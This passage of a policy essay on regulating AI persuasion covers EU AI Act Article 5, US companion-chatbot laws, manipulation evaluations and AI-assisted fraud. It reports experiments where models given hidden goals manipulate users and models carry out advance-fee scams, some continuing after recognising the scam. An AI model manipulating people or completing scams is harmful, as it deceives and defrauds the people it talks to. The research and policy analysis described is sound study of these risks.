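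Other people seek out AI's advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found voters using chatbots to research their ballots and even choose candidates. In a survey described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would look for election information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. These users start the conversation and want an answer, while campaigns struggle to get voters' attention.

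*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. A study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Different users can also get different answers. MIT researchers studying this told the New York Times that it was too early to say whether the chatbots are systematically biased (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*).

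Whether this harms voters depends on what they would otherwise have done. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their choices. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots have since become more accurate.

### Which laws the findings support

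None of this evidence supports a ban on AI persuasion as such. AI persuades better than people mainly because it supplies more information, and the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories also worked by supplying evidence. Thomas Costello, who led that experiment, and colleagues have since found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so a law aimed at persuasive power would stop both kinds of conversation.

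The evidence supports a duty of accuracy much more strongly. Listeners can't pick out the false claims, so they can't protect themselves, and the market is unlikely to punish companies whose chatbots are careless. Honest persuaders would lose little, since false claims don't seem to make a chatbot more convincing. The duty would have to fall on the companies that build and deploy the systems. After *Kohls*, an American version could hardly cover political argument in general, and no version would cover a chatbot that misleads with true statements.

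These experiments provide less support for a ban on manipulative techniques. Petition campaigns limited to facts about the issue would still have raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the full mixture of techniques. The best reason to forbid guilt-tripping is still that it wrongs the person, regardless of how well it works.

Judging by the results for GPT-4o, Rosenberg's 2026 rule against live adaptation would remove about a third of the persuasive effect. These experiments did not test his narrower ban on reading faces and voices, because they all used text.

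For elections, the number of people a campaign reaches probably matters more than how well it persuades each one. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. This supports limits on how many conversations one organisation can buy, where courts would allow them. Such limits would not cover the assistants that voters consult on their own. The danger with those assistants is that the company or a sponsor may give them hidden instructions, and requiring disclosure of such instructions would address this directly.

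The Reddit experiment supports a rule that AI must not pose as a person. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to say in their first message that a virtual assistant is writing. Such a rule would stop AI from posing as a counsellor or survivor, but it might not make its arguments less persuasive, since research has not so far found that labelling messages as AI-generated does so.

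Evidence is scarcest for cases like the fund seller. People in the donation experiments were deciding about a few pounds at most, and no ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade people to give up their savings. A law against hidden sales targets therefore has to rest on the ordinary argument against cheating customers, which would hold even if AI were no more persuasive than a human salesman.

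## Whether a law can separate manipulation from lawful persuasion

A law against cheating customers has to catch a dishonest fund seller without catching every salesman who is good at the job. The European Union has tried to make this distinction for AI in general, with a broad standard in Article 5 of its AI Act. American states have mostly listed forbidden features for companion chatbots or required chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The European standard can deal with serious financial, physical and psychological harm, but it barely covers political manipulation. The American lists are easier to apply but cover much less.

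### The conditions in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. It binds both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. The Act does not define its main terms, so the best guide to them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A system breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

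1. It uses a forbidden technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. "Purposefully manipulative" techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses, and they count even if the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

2. The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to. A minor influence is not enough. But a regulator doesn't have to prove that behaviour actually changed, only that the technique was likely to change it.

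3. The distortion "appreciably" impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. To be informed, a person needs to know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting the choice.

4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

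5. A plausible causal link runs from the technique through the decision to the harm. Providers don't answer for harm from outside causes that they could not reasonably foresee.

The rule can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a model that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its answers higher when it uses them. The rule can also cover a companion app whose developer trained it on whichever replies kept users talking. But the Commission would excuse "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider had taken suitable precautions. It takes a similar view of chatbots that make things up by mistake, provided that the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

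Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A regulator has to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, distorted behaviour and caused or risked significant harm, but does not have to show that it impaired an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that praises a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult therefore has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

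The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, describes the threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective.

### What the Commission allows

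According to the Commission, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to judge it. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason, so it is broader than rational persuasion. A charity's chatbot may describe a hungry child if the child's situation is real and the charity doesn't hide that it wants a donation.

Advertising, including advertising personalised by AI, is not manipulative in itself, but it becomes so when it uses a forbidden technique or exploits a vulnerability in a harmful way. The Commission treats compliance with data protection and consumer law as evidence that a company's advertising is not manipulative.

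Consent can also make a technique lawful. A language-learning app may use subliminal methods if it tells users about them and they freely agree.

The Commission also considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because a little discomfort is not significant harm. This example is harder to defend, since the Commission says the prohibition exists to protect autonomy as well as well-being. If autonomy matters, the smoker has reason to object even without significant harm. In practice, Article 5 protects people's control over their decisions only when losing it is likely to cause someone significant harm.

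### A shoe advertisement, a fund seller and a political chatbot

Suppose an online shop uses AI to show running shoes to people who have been reading about marathons. This is ordinary personalised advertising, and Article 5 allows it. Now suppose the shop secretly infers its customers' emotions and offers them more expensive shoes when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this kind of conduct manipulation, but Article 5 probably doesn't prohibit it, because a customer who overpays by €20 has hardly suffered significant harm.

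The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. It forbids misleading and aggressive selling and does not require significant harm. Rosenberg's proposed ban on covertly reading faces and voices would not require proof of harm either. An advertiser that used AI to aim predatory loans at people in poor postcodes could break Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act.

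The fund seller fits Article 5(1)(a) much better. If it earns a hidden commission on every sale, presenting itself as neutral is misleading, and its customers lack a fact that would probably change their decision. Whether it breaks the law then depends largely on how much they lose.

Suppose the fund grows by 5% a year before fees. A customer who invests €50,000 for 20 years ends up with about €90,000 if the annual fee is 2%, compared with about €121,000 if it is 0.5%. A loss of about €30,000 is surely significant, but a customer who invests €500 loses only about €300. If 10,000 people did that, they would lose about €3 million in total, and possibly none of them would meet the threshold. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant.

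Other laws cover most of this gap. EU investment law already requires firms to tell clients about commissions, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also applies to small losses. For the fund seller, Article 5 mainly adds a much larger fine.

The political case has a different result. Suppose the housing group tells its chatbot to use only facts that favour taller buildings. The chatbot still announces its aim at the start, but it mentions cities where rents fell after a building boom and leaves out cities where they didn't.

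The one-sided chatbot ought to fall outside Article 5, because it is open about its purpose and tenants know that a campaigner will leave out the other side's best points. A regulator could try to call it deceptive by drawing on consumer law, which the Commission recommends as a source of inspiration for Article 5. The Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way. But if Article 5 prohibited this chatbot, it would also prohibit most campaign leaflets.

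A much worse chatbot would also fall outside the ban. Suppose a property developer secretly pays for the campaign, and the chatbot poses as a neutral guide to the local vote and shames tenants who disagree. These techniques are manipulative and deceptive, and they may change how some tenants vote. But a changed vote doesn't injure tenants, make them ill or cost them money in any way a regulator could trace. The Commission accepts that individual harm can combine with harm to society, but it does not list a distorted vote as significant harm in its own right. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise observes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

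This gap matters because individual harm is hardest to find in elections, where collective harm could be largest. To close it, lawmakers would have to treat the manipulation of voters as a harm in itself and find a way to distinguish votes changed by manipulation from votes changed by lawful persuasion. A separate EU regulation requires sponsors to disclose political advertising and to get explicit consent before using personal data to target it online. That regulation would expose the developer to liability if a private conversation with a chatbot counts as an advertisement.

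### Is the law looking for the wrong thing?

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, law lecturer Tegan Cohen (2023) criticised an early draft of the Act that covered only subliminal techniques and people vulnerable through age or disability. Cohen argued that no fixed line separates what people perceive consciously from what they don't. The threshold differs from person to person and shifts with tiredness and hunger. For example, a KFC commercial once hid a dollar bill in the lettuce of a chicken burger. Attentive viewers could see it, so it is unclear whether the image was subliminal or just easy to miss. Once a viewer has noticed a hidden message, a company can also argue that it was never subliminal.

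Cohen also thought the real problem was hidden intent, not the hidden content that the draft targeted. The fund seller is a good example, since its customers read every word and still don't know the intent behind them.

The final text deals with much of this. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the rule, so a regulator no longer has to prove that a technique was subliminal. The Parliament also extended the rule to financial harm and to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally.

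More of Cohen's objection to "vulnerability" still applies. The draft sorted people into vulnerable groups and everyone else, whereas AI can look for the moment when a particular person is weak. In a sales pitch that leaked in 2017, Facebook's Australian branch said it could tell when young users felt stressed or insecure. Article 5(1)(b) still defines vulnerability by group, although lawmakers have added social and economic situation to the list. However, under Article 5(1)(a), the Commission lets authorities examine the effect on one person when a system tailors its manipulation. Almost all of the objection about harm still applies, because Cohen's example of a harm that the draft would miss was widespread voter manipulation.

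In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Boine (2025) argues that EU law rests on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will, so its ban leaves out many manipulative practices. One of Boine's concerns is repetition. A person who keeps reading sensational stories about local crime may come to believe that crime is a serious problem when it isn't. Companies can now create that impression in one chosen person by sending many messages that seem to come from different sources. Every message could be true, so a regulator who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

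Boine's example comes from targeted political messages online, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations with a chatbot have this effect. Giving up the assumption that people are mostly rational would also leave little persuasion for the law to permit. If people seldom weigh evidence for themselves, nearly all successful persuasion bypasses their judgment to some degree. The Commission's standard assumes more rationality than people have, but the law needs some assumption of that kind to allow any campaigning or advertising.

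### Lists of forbidden features

If a law lists banned chatbot behaviors, a court decides whether the chatbot did one of them, and nobody has to prove impaired judgment or harm. New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen defined "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the state attorney general can sue developers, and a court could shut down a chatbot that breaks the law.

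The chatbot may not present itself as a living human with feelings or as a child's partner, friend or professional adviser. It may not flatter the child, ask about emotions unless the child brings them up, or encourage the child to keep secrets from parents. The law also forbids sexually explicit material and the promotion of self-harm, eating disorders or drug use. Stanciuc reports civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

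If a companion bot tells a 15-year-old that it loves her and misses her when she is away, those words are enough for a violation in New York. A European regulator would have to show that the words distorted her behaviour and were likely to cause significant harm. Such harm can build up slowly, and the evidence may be months of private conversation.

But a list can be vague too. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a tutoring bot tells a pupil "great question", that might count as flattery, and if it asks whether she is worried about an exam, that might count as an emotional question. An industry group has warned that teenagers could lose access to tutoring tools. The law also affects adults, because its restrictions apply to anyone whose age the company has not checked.

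Lists also become outdated, because their drafters can only name tricks they have thought of, and a system trained to keep people talking may find new ones. A general standard like Article 5 can cover a trick that nobody foresaw.

New York also has an earlier, milder law. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares it with eleven other state laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users to help if they show signs of suicidal thinking. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency.

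Connecticut instead bars companies from offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This test could be much stricter than a duty to take reasonable measures, because a general language model can produce almost any kind of conversation if a user tries hard enough.

These laws would do little to restrict the fund seller. They cover companion chatbots, and every one except Hawaii's exempts chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions.

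### The duty to say "I am an AI"

Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because an inspector can check a conversation for the notice without deciding what manipulation is. Article 50 of the AI Act includes such a duty for chatbots, alongside rules on labelling deepfakes. Washington State's law goes further than most by requiring companies to prevent their companion bots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

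The rule stops a chatbot from posing as a person, but it does little about the fund seller, whose customers may already know they are talking to a machine. Boine lists four things people often don't know when a company uses AI to influence them: what the company wants, that it is trying to influence them at that moment, which techniques it is using, and what it knows about them. A notice that the speaker is an AI discloses none of these, whether or not it makes people harder to persuade.

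The table compares the approaches on the assumption that the shoe advertisement is ordinary and the political chatbot is open about its aim.

| Case | EU Article 5 | New York's S9051B | Duty to disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised shoe advertisement | Lawful | Not covered | Usually irrelevant |
| Fund seller with a hidden commission | Prohibited if losses are significant | Not covered | Lawful with a notice |
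| Political chatbot with true but one-sided facts | Lawful | Not covered | Lawful with a notice |
| Companion bot that tells a 15-year-old it loves her | Prohibited if significant harm is likely | Prohibited | Lawful with a notice |

A duty to disclose the sponsor and the aim would address two cases better than any of these: the fund seller who harms many people a little, and the political chatbot that hides who pays for it. Enforcing the duty would not require proof of harm. In the United States, it would be safer from free-speech challenges when applied to sales than when applied to politics.

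### Could a regulator measure manipulation?

Any rule against manipulative techniques requires someone to recognise them. The largest attempt so far is Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and gave each a choice about public policy, investment or health supplements. Some people read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive. A third group talked to a version explicitly told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

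The researchers measured conduct and results separately. To measure conduct, they had a language model look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version that only had a hidden goal. To measure results, they recorded whether people changed their minds and acted on their new view. The table shows how many of those who had preferred the other option switched to the one on offer.

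| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the share of manipulative replies more than tripled when the AI was instructed to manipulate, but the small rise in switching could be due to chance. The instruction made a detectable difference in three of the twelve comparisons, which covered three subjects and four measures of success. Two of those three were about health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt the information around them were associated with more. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the difference.

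This is a problem for Article 5, which requires a link between the technique and the decision. A company could admit that its chatbot used guilt and false urgency, then argue that its ordinary arguments would have had the same effect. The evaluation can't settle that dispute because it counts a person who changed their mind for good reasons the same as one whom the model manipulated. That is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy. Both versions of the model also hid their goal, so neither met the researchers' own test for rational persuasion. A better comparison would add a model that announced its aim and avoided every technique on the list. If people followed the model with the hidden goal much more often, the difference would be a fair estimate of what manipulation adds.

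The investment experiment is close to the case of the fund seller, though the savings were imaginary and the real bonus was about £1. Participants believed that they were testing an AI investment platform, so they knew that they were dealing with a machine, but nobody had told them what it was for. They still tended to agree that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, with an average agreement of 3.8 out of 5.

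The detector classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a borderline set that lay raters had labelled. When experts reviewed a small sample of the borderline cases, their agreement with the detector scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the lay raters was slightly worse than chance. A regulator could hardly base a fine of 7% of turnover on a borderline reply that experts and ordinary people classify differently.

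But a regulator may not need to classify every reply. In a further test with simulated users, the detector flagged 1.9% of replies from a model told only to help the user decide, 22.3% from a model with a hidden goal and 64.5% from a model told to manipulate. Those differences are large enough to distinguish the three systems, even if many individual flags are wrong. At 1.9%, a chatbot that sent a million replies a day would produce 19,000 flags without anyone having set out to manipulate. So the method suits an audit of a whole system much better than a prosecution over one conversation. California is already introducing such audits through a law, signed in September 2026, that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

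The tests would have to match the product and the country, because a good score in one setting is weak evidence about another. The model persuaded people far more effectively about investments than about health, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US.

A regulator has a simpler source of evidence against the fund seller, because the firm wrote its objective into the chatbot's instructions. Article 5 covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour as well as systems that have that effect. If the regulator can obtain the instructions, it can prove the hidden aim without measuring anyone's state of mind, and then needs to establish the likely loss. It can't do the same with a companion app that learned to make users feel guilty because guilt kept them talking. The company may never have written that tactic down, so the regulator would have to find it in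 the conversations.

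## Whether a ban stops people who intend to break it

A regulator can read a fund seller's hidden instructions only if it can find the firm and make it hand them over. People who set out to break a ban try to prevent both, and many of them are already committing a crime. But they depend on things that other people provide: a model to generate the messages, a channel to their victims (such as a phone line or a social media account) and, if they want money, a way to collect it. The law has the least power over the model, because anyone can already download a capable one. It has more power over channels and the most over payments, so it can hinder a swindler much more than a propagandist who never asks for money.

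### What a small model can do

A ban on supplying persuasive models would be most useful if only a few very expensive ones persuaded well. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their *Science* experiments that a small model could do nearly as well. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, shifted opinions by about 6 percentage points with ordinary training for conversation. Post-training for persuasion, in which a second model picked each reply, raised the effect to about 9 points, similar to the 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most persuasive commercial model tested without such tuning, a later GPT-4o, reached 11.8 points.

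However, the small model relied on a second model that was expensive to build. The researchers built the second model on GPT-4o, using OpenAI's own training service, and needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants to train it. A lone offender would struggle to copy that, but a criminal organisation that talks to thousands of people a day would find it easier. Open-weight models have also improved since then.

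Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Burtell and Woodside's warning about stolen models applies to these copies too, since anyone who has the files can keep copying them. A ban could still stop companies from publishing more persuasive models. How much that would achieve depends on how much more persuasive future models are than the ones already downloaded. In these experiments, the gap between the tuned small model and the best commercial one was less than 3 points.

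### What developers can control

Governments and companies have tried to control persuasion before a model reaches the public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. Developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

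The AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for these duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³, roughly a thirteenth of that. Someone who tunes an existing model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the tuning uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Tuning a small model to persuade takes far less. So the code may delay or prevent the release of a dangerous large model, but it would not cover the small one in the *Science* experiments.

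OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company tests for and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. Persuasion was one of those abilities until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, with a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

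OpenAI's approach relies on monitoring its customers, which it can do only while the model runs on computers it controls. Google DeepMind's approach could in principle also stop the company from publishing a model's files. But both frameworks are promises that the companies can rewrite, and neither applies to a competitor that publishes its models.

Safeguards make a difference where they remain in place. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues tested 14 models at the UK's AI Security Institute by asking for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Overall, 5.6% of the answers contained material a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% of the answers from models stripped of their safety training. Even those models mostly gave answers of little practical use.

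Models may be more likely to carry on the conversation themselves. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, asked ten models to play a seller who offers free patio furniture and wants a $70 delivery fee in advance. This is a common scam in which the furniture never arrives, but the instructions didn't call it one. All ten models, including the open-weight ones, ran on companies' computers. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). In 133 of those, the model playing the seller had identified the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages.

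The models differed greatly. Grok refused all 120 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus usually agreed to wait for payment until delivery, so it collected money in advance in only 25 conversations, compared with 104 for DeepSeek. This suggests that a law could reasonably require companies that host models to test for such scams. But the buyers were also AI, so the experiment can't show how often real people would pay. Squire also didn't test honest sellers, who sometimes charge for delivery too and would have no use for a model that refuses every such request.

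Another experiment found a clearer difference between open and closed models. John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John Gallacher ran 19 models through ten simulated romance scams each. Only open models got as far as asking for a bank transfer, in 21 of the 190 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). The researchers had programmed the victims to comply, so the experiment tested whether the models could complete a long task, not whether they could fool anyone.

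Making models more expensive would hardly help. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation, counting both sides. At that price, one $70 payment covers more than 4,600 conversations. Even if a ban made AI ten times as expensive, the scam would cover its AI costs if about one buyer in 460 paid.

The remaining control is to ban the accounts of people who misuse a model. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Offenders who run open-weight models have no account to ban, but many offenders still use commercial services.

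### What criminals want from AI

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied 163 conversations about AI on 21 cybercrime forums. The conversations took place between January and July 2025 and involved 1,661 contributors, from beginners to members of invitation-only groups.

Forum members wanted AI mainly to save labour. They discussed chatbots that would let them rehearse a deception before trying it on a company, call-centre assistants that would suggest arguments to a fraudster in real time, and artificial voices with local accents. Some wanted AI to negotiate with extortion victims. The researchers judged that AI had more potential for scams and other deception than for writing malicious software.

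Many of the tools that forum members discussed were ordinary, lawful products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about such products, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Forum members liked open-weight models because these had fewer restrictions and nobody could watch what they typed, but several complained that models running on their own computers were much weaker than commercial ones.

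Criminals also advertised their own AI products, and Dupont and colleagues counted 27. Experienced forum members dismissed many as scams, or as ordinary chatbots under a new name. About a sixth of the material contained doubts about AI. Some members thought it unreliable, and others complained that machine-written posts were spoiling the forums. Some feared that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police, or that the seller of a criminal tool would steal from them.

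The researchers concluded that in early 2025 criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". Forum posts are imperfect evidence, since some contributors were probably undercover analysts and successful criminals have reason to keep their methods secret. The data are also more than a year old. But *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes newer intelligence, from October 2026, that is consistent with this conclusion. It found criminals sharing prompts, tools and access instead of building their own models.

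AI has already become routine in romance scams, a large criminal industry. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, mostly in South-East Asia. Many were trafficking victims whose captors forced them to befriend strangers online and lead them towards fake investments. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

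In the one scam operation the researchers mapped in detail, 87% of about 300 staff found victims and won their trust. AI could probably take over much of this work. In a week-long experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. When the AI recommended an app, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human did. The sample was small, and the human partners had only six hours of training. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than AI, and that senior staff always handled the final stage, when the victim sends money.

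A ban that took AI away from these gangs would slow their work, especially in foreign languages, but they ran the same scams before they had it.

Official figures also suggest that AI still plays a minor part in fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports just over a million internet crime complaints to the FBI that year. About 22,000 of them mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The FBI warned that the true figures may be higher, and victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the messages they received. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded $929 million in total losses from romance scams.

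### What happened to spam

Spam email is the nearest precedent. It gave anyone a cheap way to approach millions of strangers, and lawmakers tried to control it while the tools for sending it remained freely available. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined 1,000 spam messages and found signs of falsehood in about two-thirds of them. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act that December.

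Despite its name, the Act allowed spam. Companies could email strangers without consent if they did not disguise where the message came from, used an honest subject line, made clear that it was an advertisement and gave a postal address. They had to stop within ten working days if a recipient asked. The Act overrode a stricter California law, due to take effect soon, that would have required consent. Officials and internet providers could sue, but ordinary recipients could not.

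Congress also asked the FTC to consider a "do not email" register, like the one for telephone sales. The FTC advised against it in 2004, because spammers would have used the register as a list of working addresses.

Compliance with the US CAN-SPAM Act varied by sender. In 2005 FTC staff tested 100 leading online shops and found that 89% honoured every request to stop sending email. But the filtering company MX Logic found that only about 3% of the unsolicited commercial email it sampled in 2004 complied with the Act. The security company Symantec reported that spam made up almost nine-tenths of all email by 2010.

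Prosecutors caught some spammers, but a broadly written law could fail in court. Jeremy Jaynes received a nine-year sentence under a Virginia law against disguising the origin of bulk email. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law also prohibited anonymous political and religious messages, which the First Amendment protects.

Filters helped recipients much more than the Act did. Early filters looked for fixed words and phrases. From about 2002, programmers turned to statistical filters that learned which words were more common in spam than in wanted mail. Large email providers could also see the same message arriving in many mailboxes and learn from users who marked it as junk. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.1% of the email in an average Gmail inbox was spam.

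Spammers kept sending messages because each one cost them almost nothing. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a network of hijacked computers and made its advertisements link to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases.

The spammers' main weakness was their reliance on banks to process those few purchases. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed almost a billion web links from spam and made more than 100 test purchases to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the drugs, imitation luxury goods and software advertised in the spam they studied.

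The banks were a choke point, a service that wrongdoers need and that the law or another authority can reach. A spammer could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. Finding another bank took much longer, because few would accept such customers. *Priceless* (2012), by Damon McCoy and colleagues, describes how drug and software companies complained to the card networks, which then pressured the banks. Many sellers lost their accounts, and one wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

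This success owed little to the CAN-SPAM Act. The card networks had contracts that forbade illegal sales, and the brand owners had a strong motive to complain.

### Where persuasion differs from spam

The comparison supports putting pressure on payment services, since most swindlers still need to collect money. Squire's delivery scam depended on payment apps such as Venmo and PayPal. A marketplace that held the fee until the furniture arrived would defeat the scam no matter which model wrote the messages.

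Since October 2024, British rules have also made banks and payment firms refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. The sender's and receiver's firms split the cost, so both have reason to stop suspicious payments. But the rules don't cover payments in cryptocurrency, which romance scammers prefer. Card networks can't refuse these payments, although the exchange where the victim buys the currency could delay the purchase.

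Conversations are harder to filter than mass email because a chatbot can write something different to each person instead of repeating the same text. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used content filters on romance-scam conversations, and the filters detected none of the scams. Most of the messages were small talk that would have been innocent between real friends. Scammers also move their victims to encrypted apps, where the service can't read the messages.

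Annoyed recipients also helped spam filters by reporting spam, but someone taken in by a persuasive chatbot may feel grateful to it and see nothing to report. Email providers wanted to block spam because it drove customers away, while a company that runs a companion app may profit from the manipulation it would have to detect.

Political persuasion differs most from spam, because nobody has to pay the persuader. A tenant whom the housing chatbot has frightened with talk of eviction votes differently, so there is no bank to identify. But wrongdoers still need a channel. Investigators traced the fake Biden calls made in New Hampshire in January 2024 to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The company whose software cloned the voice suspended the account that made the recording. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission and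 agreed to stricter checks on callers. The commission fined Kramer $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

The calls reached thousands of voters before anyone acted. But the settlement gave other carriers a reason to check their customers, which a penalty for Kramer alone would not have done.

### Whom a ban would deter

A ban would mostly deter organisations that have something to lose. The shops that honoured requests to stop had customers, assets and a known address, and so do investment firms, political parties and the makers of companion apps. Some would look for loopholes, but few would openly break the law.

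A ban would inconvenience small-time offenders who depend on commercial AI. Dupont and colleagues rated 40% of the forum conversations as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use. People at that level lose time whenever a company closes their account, and some may give up. Others will find another service or learn to run a model themselves, so the effect will probably weaken as open-weight models become easier to use.

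An extra offence would do little to deter organised fraudsters. In the United States, wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't need to prove that the victim lost money. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance scammers are ever caught. At that rate, adding ten years to the sentence would add less than two days to the average punishment across all offenders, caught or not. Better detection would deter them much more than a new offence would.

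Where fraud is already a crime, a new law can add most by placing duties on the services that fraudsters use. It could require companies that host AI models to test whether the models can be used for common scams and to share what they learn about offenders. It could also make payment firms cover part of the losses, which would work equally well whether an AI or a trafficked worker wrote the messages. None of these measures requires a ban on persuasion.

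A ban would change the law more for manipulation that is not yet a crime, such as using guilt and false urgency to influence votes. But a political operator who runs an open-weight model privately and asks voters for no money leaves little evidence. The operator's main risks would be that a former colleague talks or that a platform notices many accounts being controlled together. An operator in another country would face even less risk.

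## Whether a national law can reach across borders

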